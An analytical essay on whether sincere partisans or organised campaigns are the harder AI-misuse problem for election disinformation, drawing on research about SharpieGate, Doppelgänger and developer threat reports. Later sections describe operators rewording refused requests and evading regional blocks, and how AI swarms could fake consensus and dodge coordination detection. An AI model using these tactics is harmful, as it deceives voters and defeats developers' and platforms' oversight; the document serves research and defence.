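# Sincere Partisans and Organised Campaigns: Which Is the Harder AI Misuse Problem?

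## What the claim says and the terms it rests on

States, parties and companies plan some misleading political content and pay people to spread it. Much of the rest comes from unpaid people who believe what they post and whom nobody directs. Companies that build generative AI (software that produces text, images or video on request) have to deal with both groups, since anyone can use their products. Many of their safeguards look for bad intentions or for coordination between accounts. The claim is that the believers are therefore the harder misuse problem. It is inferred from research on disinformation, not taken whole from any one researcher.

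Both kinds of source were active before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by the security company Alethea, describes more than 50 accounts on the social network X, each about a month old, that began posting in synchronised waves on 7 October. They posed as Israelis and as French voters, and they told Americans that Democrats had turned against Israel. More than 1,000 other accounts then pushed the posts into busy, unrelated conversations, with an estimated 150,000 reposts in three days. Alethea attributes the network with high confidence to Doppelgänger, an operation that two Russian organisations, the Social Design Agency and Structura, run with state backing.

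In the same month, voters in Kansas, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee and Texas tapped one candidate's name on a touchscreen and saw another light up. Most could correct the error with another tap or a poll worker's help, according to AP's *Reported challenges with touchscreen voting machines don't signal election rigging* (2026), but some told their followers that the machines were rigged for Republicans. Election officials blamed user error or a badly calibrated screen. Constan (2026), in *Dispelling Unfounded Claims About Voting Machine Issues*, found no evidence of deliberate vote switching. A voter who posts such a story under her own name is right about what she saw on the screen but draws a false conclusion from it. She isn't lying, and nobody pays her. If she asks a chatbot to sharpen the post, or to turn her neighbours' complaints into a chart, an AI developer is involved too.

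### Words for the content and for the people

Researchers commonly call inaccurate information misinformation, whatever its origin, and reserve the word disinformation for material that someone makes or spreads to mislead. Under these definitions, the voter's post is misinformation and Doppelgänger's forged news articles are disinformation. But content can mislead without being false. Fallis (2015), in *What Is Disinformation?*, describes a television commercial that tested a roach killer against a rival brand on roaches bred to resist the rival's type of poison. The commercial showed viewers nothing false but left them with a false belief. Misleading content is a wider term for text, images, video or charts that lead people to a false belief, whether or not the individual statements in them are false.

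Philosophers also disagree about whether disinformation requires an intention to mislead. Fallis defines it as misleading information that has the function of misleading, and argues that a function can arise without anyone intending it. Some birds and squirrels, for example, give alarm calls when no predator is near, and the habit persists because the others flee and the caller eats their food. Fallis treats sincere conspiracy theorists the same way, because websites and media outlets gain an audience by promoting their claims. Simion and Kelp (2026), in *On Conceptual Disinformation*, go further and hold that disinformation requires neither an intention nor a function to mislead; convinced conspiracy theorists are one of their two examples. A sincere believer can spread disinformation on both accounts but not on the ordinary definition, and the term "misleading content" does not settle which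 is right.

An organised campaign is an effort to mislead that a state, company, party or other group plans and directs. If the organisers hide who they are, for example by using fake accounts, the campaign is an influence operation. Platform policies use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of accounts that work together while deceiving others about who they are. Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines for this in March 2019. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) reproduces the company's statement, which said it had acted on them "based on their behavior, not the content they posted".

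Campaigns also use people who do not know they are taking part. Ladislav Bittman, a disinformation practitioner who defected to the United States in 1968 and became an academic, called them unwitting agents in a 1985 book. Starbird, Arif and Wilson (2019), in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, retell a typical case from that period in which a journalist receives an anonymous tip that fits their existing beliefs and prints it as a scoop. The method is still in use. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a bogus research centre that Russian operatives used to recruit people in Latin America. As far as OpenAI could tell, these recruits did their research "in good faith".

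A sincere partisan makes or shares content for a political side, believes it, and acts without pay or instructions. She may also be an unwitting agent if a campaign is using her, but there doesn't have to be a campaign. Participatory disinformation is a mixed case, documented by researchers in the 2020 US election, in which political elites, influencers and ordinary believers produce and spread misleading claims together. Kate Starbird, who helped develop the idea, said in News Over Noise's 2026 interview *Crowdsourcing Reality* that some participants are "unwitting but willing", and that it is very hard to separate them from the people who are in on the plan.

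### Actors, behaviour and content

An investigator can judge a campaign by its actors, behaviour or content, which François called the "ABC" of disinformation. Manipulative actors take part "knowingly and with clear intent" and conceal who they are. Deceptive behaviour covers techniques such as bot armies and paid engagement, which make a handful of people look like a crowd. Harmful content includes false cancer cures and doctored videos. The Doppelgänger campaign can be identified by any of the three, since it has Russian operators, bulk-created accounts and forged articles.

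The actor criterion fails when the actor is sincere, because it requires an intent that a sincere person lacks. François deliberately left such people out, focusing on well-funded military, intelligence and campaign organisations and setting aside the lone amateur posting from bed. The behaviour criterion remains usable in principle, but an investigator would find nothing in the behaviour of a voter who posts once from her own account. It can also produce false positives, because thousands of real people who repeat the same rumour on the same evening look much like a network. Starbird and colleagues call telling orchestrated activity from organic crowds a persistent challenge for researchers and platforms.

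The remaining criterion is content, where intervention is hardest to justify. François wrote the paper for a transatlantic working group on content moderation and free expression. Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC* reports that the group advised policymakers to target bad actors and deceptive behaviour and to avoid decisions based on content, because much of the content may be protected speech. The advice is sensible for Doppelgänger, but it rules out the only criterion that would apply to the voter. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposes distribution as a further criterion, which does not depend on anyone's motives.

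### Whether anyone can deceive without meaning to

Amateur deception, the production and spread of misleading content by sincere partisans, sounds like a contradiction. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A voter who believes her own story cannot do that. The dictionary definition requires only causing someone to believe what is false. In the encyclopedia's example, Steffi wrongly thinks that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, which counts as deceiving him under the dictionary definition. Some philosophers accept this result, but many others reject it and use "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Usage varies even within the encyclopedia. Its *Self-Deception* (2006) describes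 a man who mishears a weather forecast, passes it on, and so deceives a friend "albeit unintentionally".

In "amateur deception", the word "deception" refers to the effect on the audience, and most of the people involved do not intend to deceive. Anyone who prefers the strict definition, which requires intent, can substitute "misleading" without changing the argument. The distinction still matters in practice, because calling someone deceptive is usually an accusation, and a company that cannot show intent has no grounds for it. *Information hazards as activity and content* proposes separating content from intention in the concept of misinformation, so that people can address a claim's effect on its audience without first establishing why someone made it.

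Several states of mind can produce the same post claiming that a voting machine was rigged. A liar says what she believes is false and wants others to believe it, like a party worker who watched the machine work perfectly and writes that it switched her vote. In sincere error, the writer believes the claim but is wrong, like a voter who mistakes a badly calibrated screen for fraud. In self-deception, a motive sustains a false belief against the evidence. For example, a poll worker fixes the screen and the printed ballot shows the right name, but the voter still believes the machine was rigged because she cannot bear the thought that her side might lose fairly.

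In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt added indifference to truth. An influencer who reposts the story to gain followers, and never wonders whether it happened, is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter does not care what is true and may say something true by accident.

Sincere partisans include people who are simply mistaken and, on most accounts, people who deceive themselves. According to the encyclopedia's entry on self-deception, members of a like-minded group can also sustain one another's false beliefs without anyone planning it, a description that fits many partisan forums. Indifferent sharers are not sincere partisans, but they look the same from outside. In the interview, Starbird gives the example of the 2024 rumour that immigrants were eating pets, which some people believed and others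 passed on because it suited their politics. A chatbot asked to polish the rigged-machine story gets the same words from all of them.

### What AI developers use against misuse

A usage policy sets out what an AI company's customers may do with its models. The company can enforce it by examining how accounts are used and closing those that break the rules. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports bans on two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One cluster had generated comments and images that blamed new data centres for rising household electricity prices. OpenAI described the debate over American AI policy as legitimate but objected to covert attempts to manipulate it. An Ohio householder who sincerely held the same view and asked ChatGPT to write the same comment would presumably have kept her account.

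Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Developers collect example requests with the responses they want, some of them refusals, and adjust the model until it tends to respond that way to similar requests. The model's response then has to be based on the current conversation, whereas staff who enforce a usage policy can compare many accounts over weeks. The purpose is clear from a request for fifty comments in the voices of fifty invented voters, but not from a request to tidy up a post about what happened at the polling place. Developers can also use output-centred safeguards, which limit or alter what the model produces instead of judging why the user asks. A simple example is a label that marks every generated image as AI-made.

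A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what means, and what a defence must stop. Threat models are standard in computer security, the field to which François traces the hunt for manipulative actors on social media. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) follows this pattern in its accounts of a Russian and an Iranian operation, describing first the actor, then the methods and then the impact. Engineers build defences against the threats in the model and analysts search for those threats, so people whom the model omits tend to go unnoticed. Sincere partisans are easy to omit because they have no organisation to name and no plan to disrupt. Facebook's staff acknowledged this gap in an internal report after the 2020 election.

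### What "harder" means

Misleading content can be hard to detect, hard to forbid legitimately or hard to prevent, and one of these can be true without the others. Detection is hard when a company cannot tell the content from ordinary political talk. Doppelgänger's operators created accounts in bulk and timed bursts of posts to the second, leaving traces that the voter does not.

Content is hard to forbid legitimately when a company could not defend a rule against it to the people who must follow that rule. Hardly anyone would defend a right to run 1,000 fake accounts, but many people, including some who are sure the voter is wrong, would defend her right to say what she thinks happened to her ballot.

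Content is hard to prevent when safeguards fail to stop it even after the company has found it and has a rule against it. States may well be harder to stop in this sense. Doppelgänger came back despite American and European sanctions and the US Department of Justice's seizure of its web domains, and its operators had kept cloned news sites in reserve for 17 months. The voter lacks such resources but doesn't need them, because she can write her post without AI.

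The claim is about how hard misuse is to detect, legitimately prohibit and prevent, not how much harm it does. Harm depends on how many people see the content, believe it and act on it, and a very hard problem can be fairly minor. Alethea found that individual Doppelgänger posts drew little authentic engagement, and AP reported that the voters with touchscreen trouble were generally able to cast the ballots they intended. The claim could be true even if state campaigns did far more damage, and a person could accept it about prohibition while rejecting it about prevention.

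The claim is that sincere partisans are the harder problem, because safeguards are built to detect malice and coordination, and sincere partisans show neither. Defenders of the existing focus on organised campaigns reply that these remain harder to stop, since they have the money, skill and patience to adapt to each new defence. Sceptics about the technology hold that AI adds little to amateur deception, because believers always had material and the means to spread it. A fourth view is that sincere partisan content is political speech, not misuse, and that AI developers should not treat it as a threat.

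## The case that sincere participants are the harder problem

Most of the research behind the claim comes from a group around Kate Starbird at the University of Washington. Pistorius (2026), in *From online rumors to participatory disinformation*, recounts that one of the group's first major studies looked at Twitter after the Boston Marathon bombings of 2013, when well-meaning strangers pieced together what had happened from incomplete information and sometimes got it wrong. The group later studied conspiracy theories and foreign propaganda, and kept finding sincere people involved. These studies are about social media, and the main ones use data from before chatbots were widely used, so applying them to AI developers requires a further inference.

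### Crowds that do a campaign's work

Starbird and colleagues compared three efforts to shape opinion on Twitter, all with ties to the Russian government's information apparatus. The efforts differed in how much anyone directed the participants.

The most tightly run campaign was that of the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans before the 2016 US election. Supervisors assigned the staff topics for each shift. About 300 of the agency's more than 3,000 accounts imitated either Black Lives Matter activists or white conservatives, and these drew 85 per cent of the retweets of its English-language posts, some 18.5 million. The agency used audiences that others had built. It first posted about Black Lives Matter about 18 months after the movement began, and on the right it attached itself to an existing network of conservative activists. Starbird's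 group had published a study of the Black Lives Matter debate without knowing that the agency was taking part. When a congressional committee released a list of the agency's accounts, the researchers recognised several from their own paper.

Nobody ran the campaign against the White Helmets in this way. The White Helmets are volunteers who rescue people after air strikes in rebel-held parts of Syria, and their videos drew international sympathy for the victims. Hostile accounts outnumbered supportive ones by about 40 per cent and produced about three times as many tweets. The core accounts were not bots, and most seemed to belong to real activists rather than paid trolls. Many of these activists had come from anti-war or pro-Palestinian causes. One of them would quote a tweet that praised the White Helmets and tag several allies, who then joined in with replies without being told to. Russian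 state media raised the standing of the most prominent hostile writers by interviewing them. Starbird and colleagues call this campaign "cultivated" and the Russian agency's "orchestrated".

Conspiracy theories about mass shootings needed even less direction. After the attack on the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, users argued over whether it had never happened or was a "false flag" whose real perpetrators were in hiding. They settled on the false flag because it fitted the emerging evidence better. Websites, including Russian and Iranian government outlets, published articles that kept such theories going but did not start each episode. Most participants appeared to be true believers.

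Here, crowds did jobs that a propaganda office would otherwise have to pay for. They found material, fitted it to a story, answered critics and taught newcomers how to join in. Starbird and colleagues concluded that rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour would struggle with a campaign once real people had taken it up. A platform could instead ask whether a post belongs to a campaign designed to mislead, but it would then remove posts that sincere activists had shared or even written, which is hard to reconcile with a commitment to free speech. The researchers also admitted that when an operation amplified progressive messages that members of the team agreed with, they began to doubt that it was an operation at all.

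The evidence comes mostly from public posts, which do not reveal private messages or payments, and the authors think some hidden coordination against the White Helmets is likely. So calling a crowd "organic" on this evidence means only that nobody found an organiser.

### Three rumours from the 2020 election

In the 2020 US election, the main figures were domestic and undisguised. Starbird published a study of it in 2023 with Renée DiResta and Matt DeButts of Stanford University. They drew on more than a billion tweets about voting from August 2020 to January 2021 and followed three misleading stories of fraud, each with more than 25,000 tweets. They chose stories that they had already documented in real time, and they do not claim that the three are representative.

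Officials in some places, including Arizona, recommended Sharpies for in-person voting because the ink dries quickly and does not smear the ballot readers. Voters said the ink bled through the paper, and they were right. Some people concluded that machines were rejecting the ballots and that the voters had lost their votes, a story that became known as SharpieGate. In fact, machines rarely rejected the ballots, and officials counted the rejected ones by other methods.

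The researchers divide the story's spread into five stages. On the morning of election day, 3 November, people were trying to explain something odd. A Chicago voter with few followers tweeted at 6:31 that the ballot reader had trouble reading his ballot, and nobody responded. Half an hour later a conservative media personality in the city, with 22,500 followers, advised people to bring their own pens. Her posts that day drew 578 retweets and quotes, 46 per cent of all Sharpie-related tweets. In Arizona an account with about 3,000 followers posted a picture of a ballot with ink showing through, asked "Electioneering?", and got 19 retweets.

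After the polls closed, the complaint about pens became an accusation of fraud. A right-wing activist in Arizona posted a Facebook video of a woman who said officials were forcing Sharpies on voters and invalidating their votes. At 10:20 p.m. Arizona time, Fox News declared Joe Biden the winner of the state. Within an hour, a conservative activist on Twitter accused Democrats of using the pens to cheat. Another account posted the video on Twitter, where users retweeted or quoted it 18,268 times.

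One of those users was an Arizona woman with few followers. She wrote that voters had deliberately been given Sharpies to cancel their votes, and pleaded for somebody to listen. Others retweeted her post 8,941 times and quoted it 1,461 times. Over the next few hours she tried to alert the chair of the state Republican Party and the White House press secretary. Then she read a correction on a local news site, which quoted the county elections department, and deleted her posts. Retweets and quotes of five posts, including hers, account for half of the story's growth in this second stage. Three of the five came from accounts with small followings.

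Prominent conservatives picked up the story on 4 November. Shortly before 10 a.m. Arizona time, the political operative Matt Schlapp wrote that Sharpies were "apparently" invalidating ballots in Republican precincts. His post drew 15,242 retweets and quotes, and two of President Trump's sons helped spread the story. Between 10 and 11:30 a.m., the story drew more than 80,000 tweets and more amplification than in the previous 24 hours. In the fourth stage, large media accounts posted fact-checks. Far fewer people retweeted these than had retweeted the rumour, but interest fell while they circulated.

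The rumour revived on 5 November, when the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo listed the pens alongside other supposed irregularities. Her post set off about 25,000 SharpieGate tweets in its first hour, and Eric Trump quoted it and called for the FBI and the Department of Justice to act. After that, the pens became one of many claims used to argue that the election was stolen. All these counts are approximate because Twitter's limits on data collection kept the researchers from collecting roughly 30 per cent of the SharpieGate tweets.

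The other two stories started with more prominent sources. Sonoma Ballots began on 25 September with photographs of what looked like discarded ballots in a Californian dumpster. They were empty envelopes from the 2018 election, which the county was throwing away in line with its guidelines. A self-described journalist with 245,000 followers posted the pictures with the words "Big if true", and the hyper-partisan site Gateway Pundit published them about five hours later. The two account for 75 per cent of the tweets about the story. But the photographs came from someone else, whom Gateway Pundit called a reader.

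MaidenGate began a week after the vote, when a woman with 86,000 followers, whom the researchers call L, tweeted that somebody had used an old registration to steal her mother's vote in Michigan. She asked her followers to check for registrations under their own former names and republished the replies that seemed to confirm her suspicion. The story spread through more than 140,000 tweets, but no evidence of such a scheme emerged.

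Sincerity is an inference in each of these cases. The inference is good for the Arizona woman, who deleted a hugely successful post after reading a correction, because someone lying for effect would have little reason to do that. It is much weaker for the influencers, because a believer and an opportunist might both use phrases such as "apparently" and "Big if true", which let a writer spread a claim and disown it later.

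### Trading up and improvisation

When the Arizona woman tagged party officials, she was trading up, or moving content from an account few people see to one many people see. The person who sent the Sonoma photographs to partisan journalists did the same. An influencer who shares the content gets fresh material from an eyewitness and gives the eyewitness an audience in return.

Trading up makes it hard to know in advance which posts will matter. The Chicago voter's complaint didn't spread, but the Arizona woman's reached the White House press secretary's notifications and then spread around the country. If a chatbot had helped both of them with their wording, its developer would have seen similar complaints about pens from two people with few followers.

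Starbird, DiResta and DeButts describe the whole process as improvisation. Like jazz musicians, the participants had no script, but they shared a purpose and some loose rules, and they took turns to lead. In 2020 the purpose was to find evidence of fraud. The rules became clearer with each story: look for a problem with voting, gather evidence that it is systematic, get an influencer's attention, organise witnesses to sign affidavits, then start again. People with small accounts reported their own experiences, and mid-sized influencers collected the reports and passed them to larger accounts. Those accounts interpreted the reports, and the largest accounts supplied the audience. Some participants changed roles. L, for example, had 345 Twitter followers at the start of the pandemic and ended up organising an investigation.

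Sincere participants also already know the usual story of election fraud. *New Election, Same Old Story* (Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 568 rumours from the 2020 and 2022 elections by their recurring elements, such as white vans, "found" ballots and machines that switch votes. Most of the rumours combined an actor, an object and an action, and in nearly all of them someone either commits fraud or could easily do so. The paper compares this to fan fiction. A voter who sees a van outside a counting centre at night can fit it into the familiar plot without instructions from a campaign.

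### How far political leaders were in charge

According to the 2023 study, however, Trump and his allies had taught voters that story by saying for months that the election would be rigged. His campaign recruited an "Army for Trump" and gave its supporters instructions for observing the polls and online forms for reporting problems. Hendrix (2021), in *Anatomy of the Big Lie*, describes volunteers who went out with smartphones to collect evidence, and a White House spokesman who then used such reports on television. When challenged on the lack of proof, the spokesman said that people were finding ballots in bins and ditches, and that everyone could see it on their local news.

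Leaders set an expectation, supporters looked for evidence that fit it, and leaders amplified what the supporters found. Starbird and her co-authors therefore call the effort a hybrid, with top-down and bottom-up elements in all three stories. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024) adds that in 2020 and 2022, influencers and politicians lent their credibility to doubts about the voting process, and the volume of public engagement made the problems look large enough to change a result.

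A rival account gives the crowd a much smaller role. Benkler, Tilton and colleagues (2020), in *Mail-In Voter Fraud*, analysed 55,000 online news stories, five million tweets and 75,000 public Facebook posts about fraud and postal voting from March to August 2020. They asked whether falsehoods mainly reach the public directly through social media, start on social media and then spread to the mass media, or start with political and media elites. They identified the days when attention jumped and looked for the event behind each jump. Almost every time it was a tweet, a press briefing or a television interview by Trump, often with support from his party and campaign. They found no peak that an online disinformation campaign had driven without an obvious trigger from the elite. They concluded that social media played a secondary role, and that editors at television networks and news agencies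 could do more about the problem than fact-checkers on Facebook.

One of their examples shows a risk of studying rumours from the bottom up. In August 2020 a Facebook post claimed that half a million postal ballots had turned up in Virginia, with more in Nevada, and that some bore the names of dead people and pets. Two fact-checking organisations examined it as Facebook misinformation. The post looked like the work of ordinary users, but the core of its story came from the partisan site Just the News and the Trump campaign, which had been promoting it for days on the basis of a real mistake with application forms. Trump had repeated it at a press conference hours before the post appeared.

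Starbird, DiResta and DeButts reply that the top-down account is right about where the expectation of fraud came from but leaves out how particular stories took shape. Benkler and colleagues' data end on 31 August, before any of the three stories began. The two teams also measured different things. A president can cause every jump in attention to voter fraud over six months and still know nothing about pens in Maricopa County until his supporters complain about them. Most of the evidence fits both accounts, and together they describe sincere partisans who work hard for a campaign they did not start, which is a weaker claim than that the crowd misled itself.

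### The argument and its premises

Put together from this research, the argument that sincere partisans are harder to deal with than organised campaigns has five premises:

1. Sincere partisans are who they appear to be, so there is no false identity to detect.
2. Nobody directs them, so there is no central operator to remove.
3. Their claims mix true and false parts, so checking the facts does not settle what to do.
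4. Much of what they say is political speech that deserves protection.
5. When a company removes some of them, others take their place.

If all five are true, the usual methods against an influence operation don't apply. Investigators have no one to unmask and no headquarters to shut down, and moderators who review the content find half-truths that people have a right to express.

The premise about identity is the most secure. The Fulcrum contrasts earlier foreign operations with the false stories of 2020, which came from real people using authentic accounts. Such people are also hard to recognise by type. *Data Visualization Influencers* (2026), a study of people who post partisan charts on X, notes that they are often not extremists or state operatives, and that they include scientists and financial professionals. Platforms can still enforce their rules against people who use their real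 names, though. Accounts that Twitter later suspended had posted 32 per cent of the Sonoma Ballots tweets, including six of the ten most retweeted. The premise is stronger for an AI developer, which may see only a request from an ordinary subscriber, with no record of what that person has posted elsewhere.

No operator ran SharpieGate, but a crowd can depend on a few people even when no one directs it. Seventy per cent of the MaidenGate tweets were retweets, quotes or mentions of L, and organisers of the Stop the Steal movement promoted her story with a livestream and a shared document with advice on filing complaints. On Truth Social, Trump's own network, most users who spread election rumours in 2024 did so only once or twice, while 4.4 per cent posted 25 or more each, according to *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026). Starbird, DiResta and DeButts accept that sincere audiences are a difficult target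 and suggest that platforms concentrate on the influencers who repeatedly motivate, guide and amplify them. So the research behind the argument also includes a way around one of its premises, at least for social media companies. Even for them it is not simple, and Facebook conceded in its internal report on Stop the Steal that it had failed to stop the movement.

The SharpieGate claim mixed truth and falsehood. A fact-checker who confirms that the ink bled through has confirmed the part that made people believe the rest. Starbird told Pistorius's readers much the same in her recent keynote. She said people are misled by "faulty frames" as well as by bad facts, and a frame is harder to correct because people use it to interpret the facts. But organised campaigns also mix truth and falsehood. Bittman, the defector, held that an effective campaign needs a "rational core" of plausible, verifiable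 information. *Mobilizing Manufactured Reality* (Prochaska, Duskin et al., 2023) likewise defines a disinformation campaign as a strategic mixture of true, false and misleading claims. This mixture makes misleading content hard to judge, whoever produces it, so it gives no reason to think sincere partisans are a harder problem than professionals.

Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues think their catalogue of recurring story elements could help researchers spot new rumours early and perhaps predict them. A safeguard could use the catalogue in the same way, which would not require knowing who wrote a post or why. But a familiar element is not evidence that a post is false. The catalogue includes stories of vote-switching machines, and the voters in AP's report on touchscreen trouble did see the wrong name light up.

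The case for protecting the speech is strongest for people like the Arizona woman. She was complaining to public officials about the conduct of an election in which she had a vote, and a company that silenced such complaints would sooner or later silence one that was correct. Prochaska, Duskin and colleagues also point out that the presence of true believers makes it hard to tell where a disinformation campaign ends and a genuine social movement begins. Still, the protection does not depend on sincerity, since Schlapp was an experienced operative and his post was political speech too. An influence operation differs from both because it deceives people about who is speaking, and a company can forbid that deception without taking a position on the pens. This premise therefore supports the claim about what companies can legitimately prohibit, but has little bearing on what they can detect or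 prevent.

The premise that others will replace removed participants has been tested better than the other premises, but has the least support. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, studied the aftermath in a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Less misinformation circulated, both from the removed accounts and from people who had followed them, whereas the total should have recovered if others had taken over. Many other spreaders who had not been removed chose to leave Twitter. The researchers could not determine how much of the fall was due to the removals, because they coincided with the attack and the reaction to it.

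The removed users may also have carried on elsewhere. Manoel Ribeiro, a researcher on content moderation, told Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, that users in other cases had consistently moved to services such as Telegram and Gab, so a fall on Twitter might be matched by a rise elsewhere. Stories also seem easier to replace than people. Within about two hours of the post accusing Arizona Democrats, Twitter suspended the activist who wrote it, but the rumour grew all night. Twitter suspended L too, and within days the movement was working on other theories.

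None of this distinguishes sincere partisans from states, since Doppelgänger also came back. Twitter's experience also doesn't carry over neatly to AI, because a platform that removes an influencer takes away her audience. If an AI company closes her account, she loses a writing tool but keeps her followers and can still write without it.

The five premises also overlook one advantage of dealing with sincere people: they can change their minds. The Arizona woman stopped because she learned something new from a local news site. A correction would not have stopped the staff in St Petersburg, whose job was to post regardless. One case cannot show how often sincere people respond this way, and her change of mind did not stop the story, which peaked through accounts far larger than hers. But her case suggests that accurate information, offered early enough, may work on some sincere partisans where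 detection and removal do not.

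## The case that organised campaigns remain the harder problem

Corrections do not stop people whose job is to mislead, and those who think organised campaigns are the harder problem expect other defences to work little better. A campaign can pay people to look for a way round each new defence. Generative AI may now also let it cheaply imitate a crowd of supporters, which only real movements used to have.

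### What operators do when a model refuses

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, the company's AI model, until Anthropic closed their accounts. Some operators negotiated when Claude objected to their requests. A technology firm in Istanbul was using Claude to build an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake accounts on X. When Claude refused a request, the operator proposed blander wording and kept working towards the same result. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score a radio station's staff, partly on their politics. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator kept it under a neutral name.

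Other operators worked on getting access. Anthropic blocks Claude in Iran, so Iranian state propagandists signed up with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects more accounts from the same source.

Refusing one user also does little to hinder a large state operation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT declined. The same user had asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. From these requests, OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent.

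Sincere partisans can reword a request too, but few would maintain 29 accounts to do it. Persistence is therefore a strong reason to see organised campaigns as the harder problem, though it is less clear that persistence is enough to overcome defences. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 specialists in online safety, including some who work on elections. The specialists expected attackers with generative AI to outpace existing defences at first, and defenders to catch up later by using AI to detect harmful content and investigate its sources.

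### A crowd without people

In 2016 a fake crowd needed paid staff and could still reach few new people. The Internet Research Agency drew many retweets, but one per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science*, 2026) treats this as a sign of how slow and expensive human operators are. It also notes that the agency wanted to spread distrust, so it may not have failed entirely. The paper argues that AI can remove the limits on labour.

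They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks) with five properties. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms at once.

To spread the story of the rigged voting machine, a swarm might start some weeks before the election by mapping the online groups in a county and finding out who has influence in them. Invented residents then join these groups and chat about other things. When a touchscreen malfunctions on election day, they complain about it in local slang and at irregular times, like one another's posts and answer doubters. The system compares the responses to different versions of the complaint, drops those that get little response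 and spreads the successful ones to other groups. After the election, the invented residents stay in the groups so that they can be used to spread the next story.

A swarm could do all this without saying anything new or false. In UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder calls the danger "synthetic consensus", the engineered illusion that everyone agrees. People treat their neighbours' opinions as evidence, which is reasonable if the neighbours formed them independently. Someone who reads 40 reports of trouble with a voting machine has 40 reasons to suspect a fault if they came from separate voters, but at most one if a single operator wrote them all, and the reader cannot tell which is the case.

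Detection is harder too. Investigators usually find coordinated accounts, such as Doppelgänger's, by looking for similarities that would be very unlikely if the accounts were independent. Agents that write differently and post at different hours would share fewer of these similarities, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms on the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. They do not expect any detector to be foolproof, but aim to make attacks more expensive and discovery more likely.

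According to the paper, these harms depend on platforms that reward engagement and do little to check where content comes from, and they may shrink as people become more sceptical or move to smaller communities. In October 2026, some of the same researchers qualified the threat further, writing in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

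They arrange AI-assisted campaigns on a ladder of four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of invented personas that AI helps to keep distinct.
3. Agents adjust messages and targets across accounts with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

Most of the operations that AI companies exposed in 2026 belong on the first two levels. For example, the people behind the accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) used invented American personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues think operations that combine people and AI are the more immediate risk, because people supply local knowledge, established accounts and judgement. They cite a state-backed campaign that published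 more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment that detected no loss of credibility.

### Whether a model can run a campaign alone

Anthropic has tested part of the swarm scenario. Before it launched Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, it checked for the first time whether its models could plan and run a multi-step influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the latest models, with training and safeguards in place, refused nearly every task. When Anthropic ran the tests without its safeguards to measure the models' capabilities, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and the company judged that even these two would need "substantial human direction".

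These two results support both sides. The refusals suggest that an openly deceptive campaign is a fairly easy target for safeguards, since the task itself makes its purpose clear. The tests without safeguards suggest that models were quickly becoming more capable of running one, because earlier models had not managed half of the tasks. Anthropic has released newer models since April, and the best of them could probably do more. Refusals also don't protect against an operator who uses private computers to run an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small models of this kind wrote short political posts for invented personas on ordinary hardware, although nobody has tested them in a coordinated campaign outside the laboratory.

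Anthropic's test also did not measure whether completing a task would win over an audience. One real operation in Anthropic's September report came close to the scenario. A network that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. Even there, a committee approved the content and people corrected it.

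### How far the exposed operations reached

Anthropic and OpenAI rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content that stays within one community on one platform) to Category Six. Most of the content in Anthropic's cases drew little or no authentic engagement.

The French advertising agency LKM Company ran one of the largest operations by output. It used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 invented news sites. More than 250 fake commenting accounts then promoted them. The agency rewrote stories in opposite political directions for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying. Few real readers responded, and Anthropic put the operation in Category Two.

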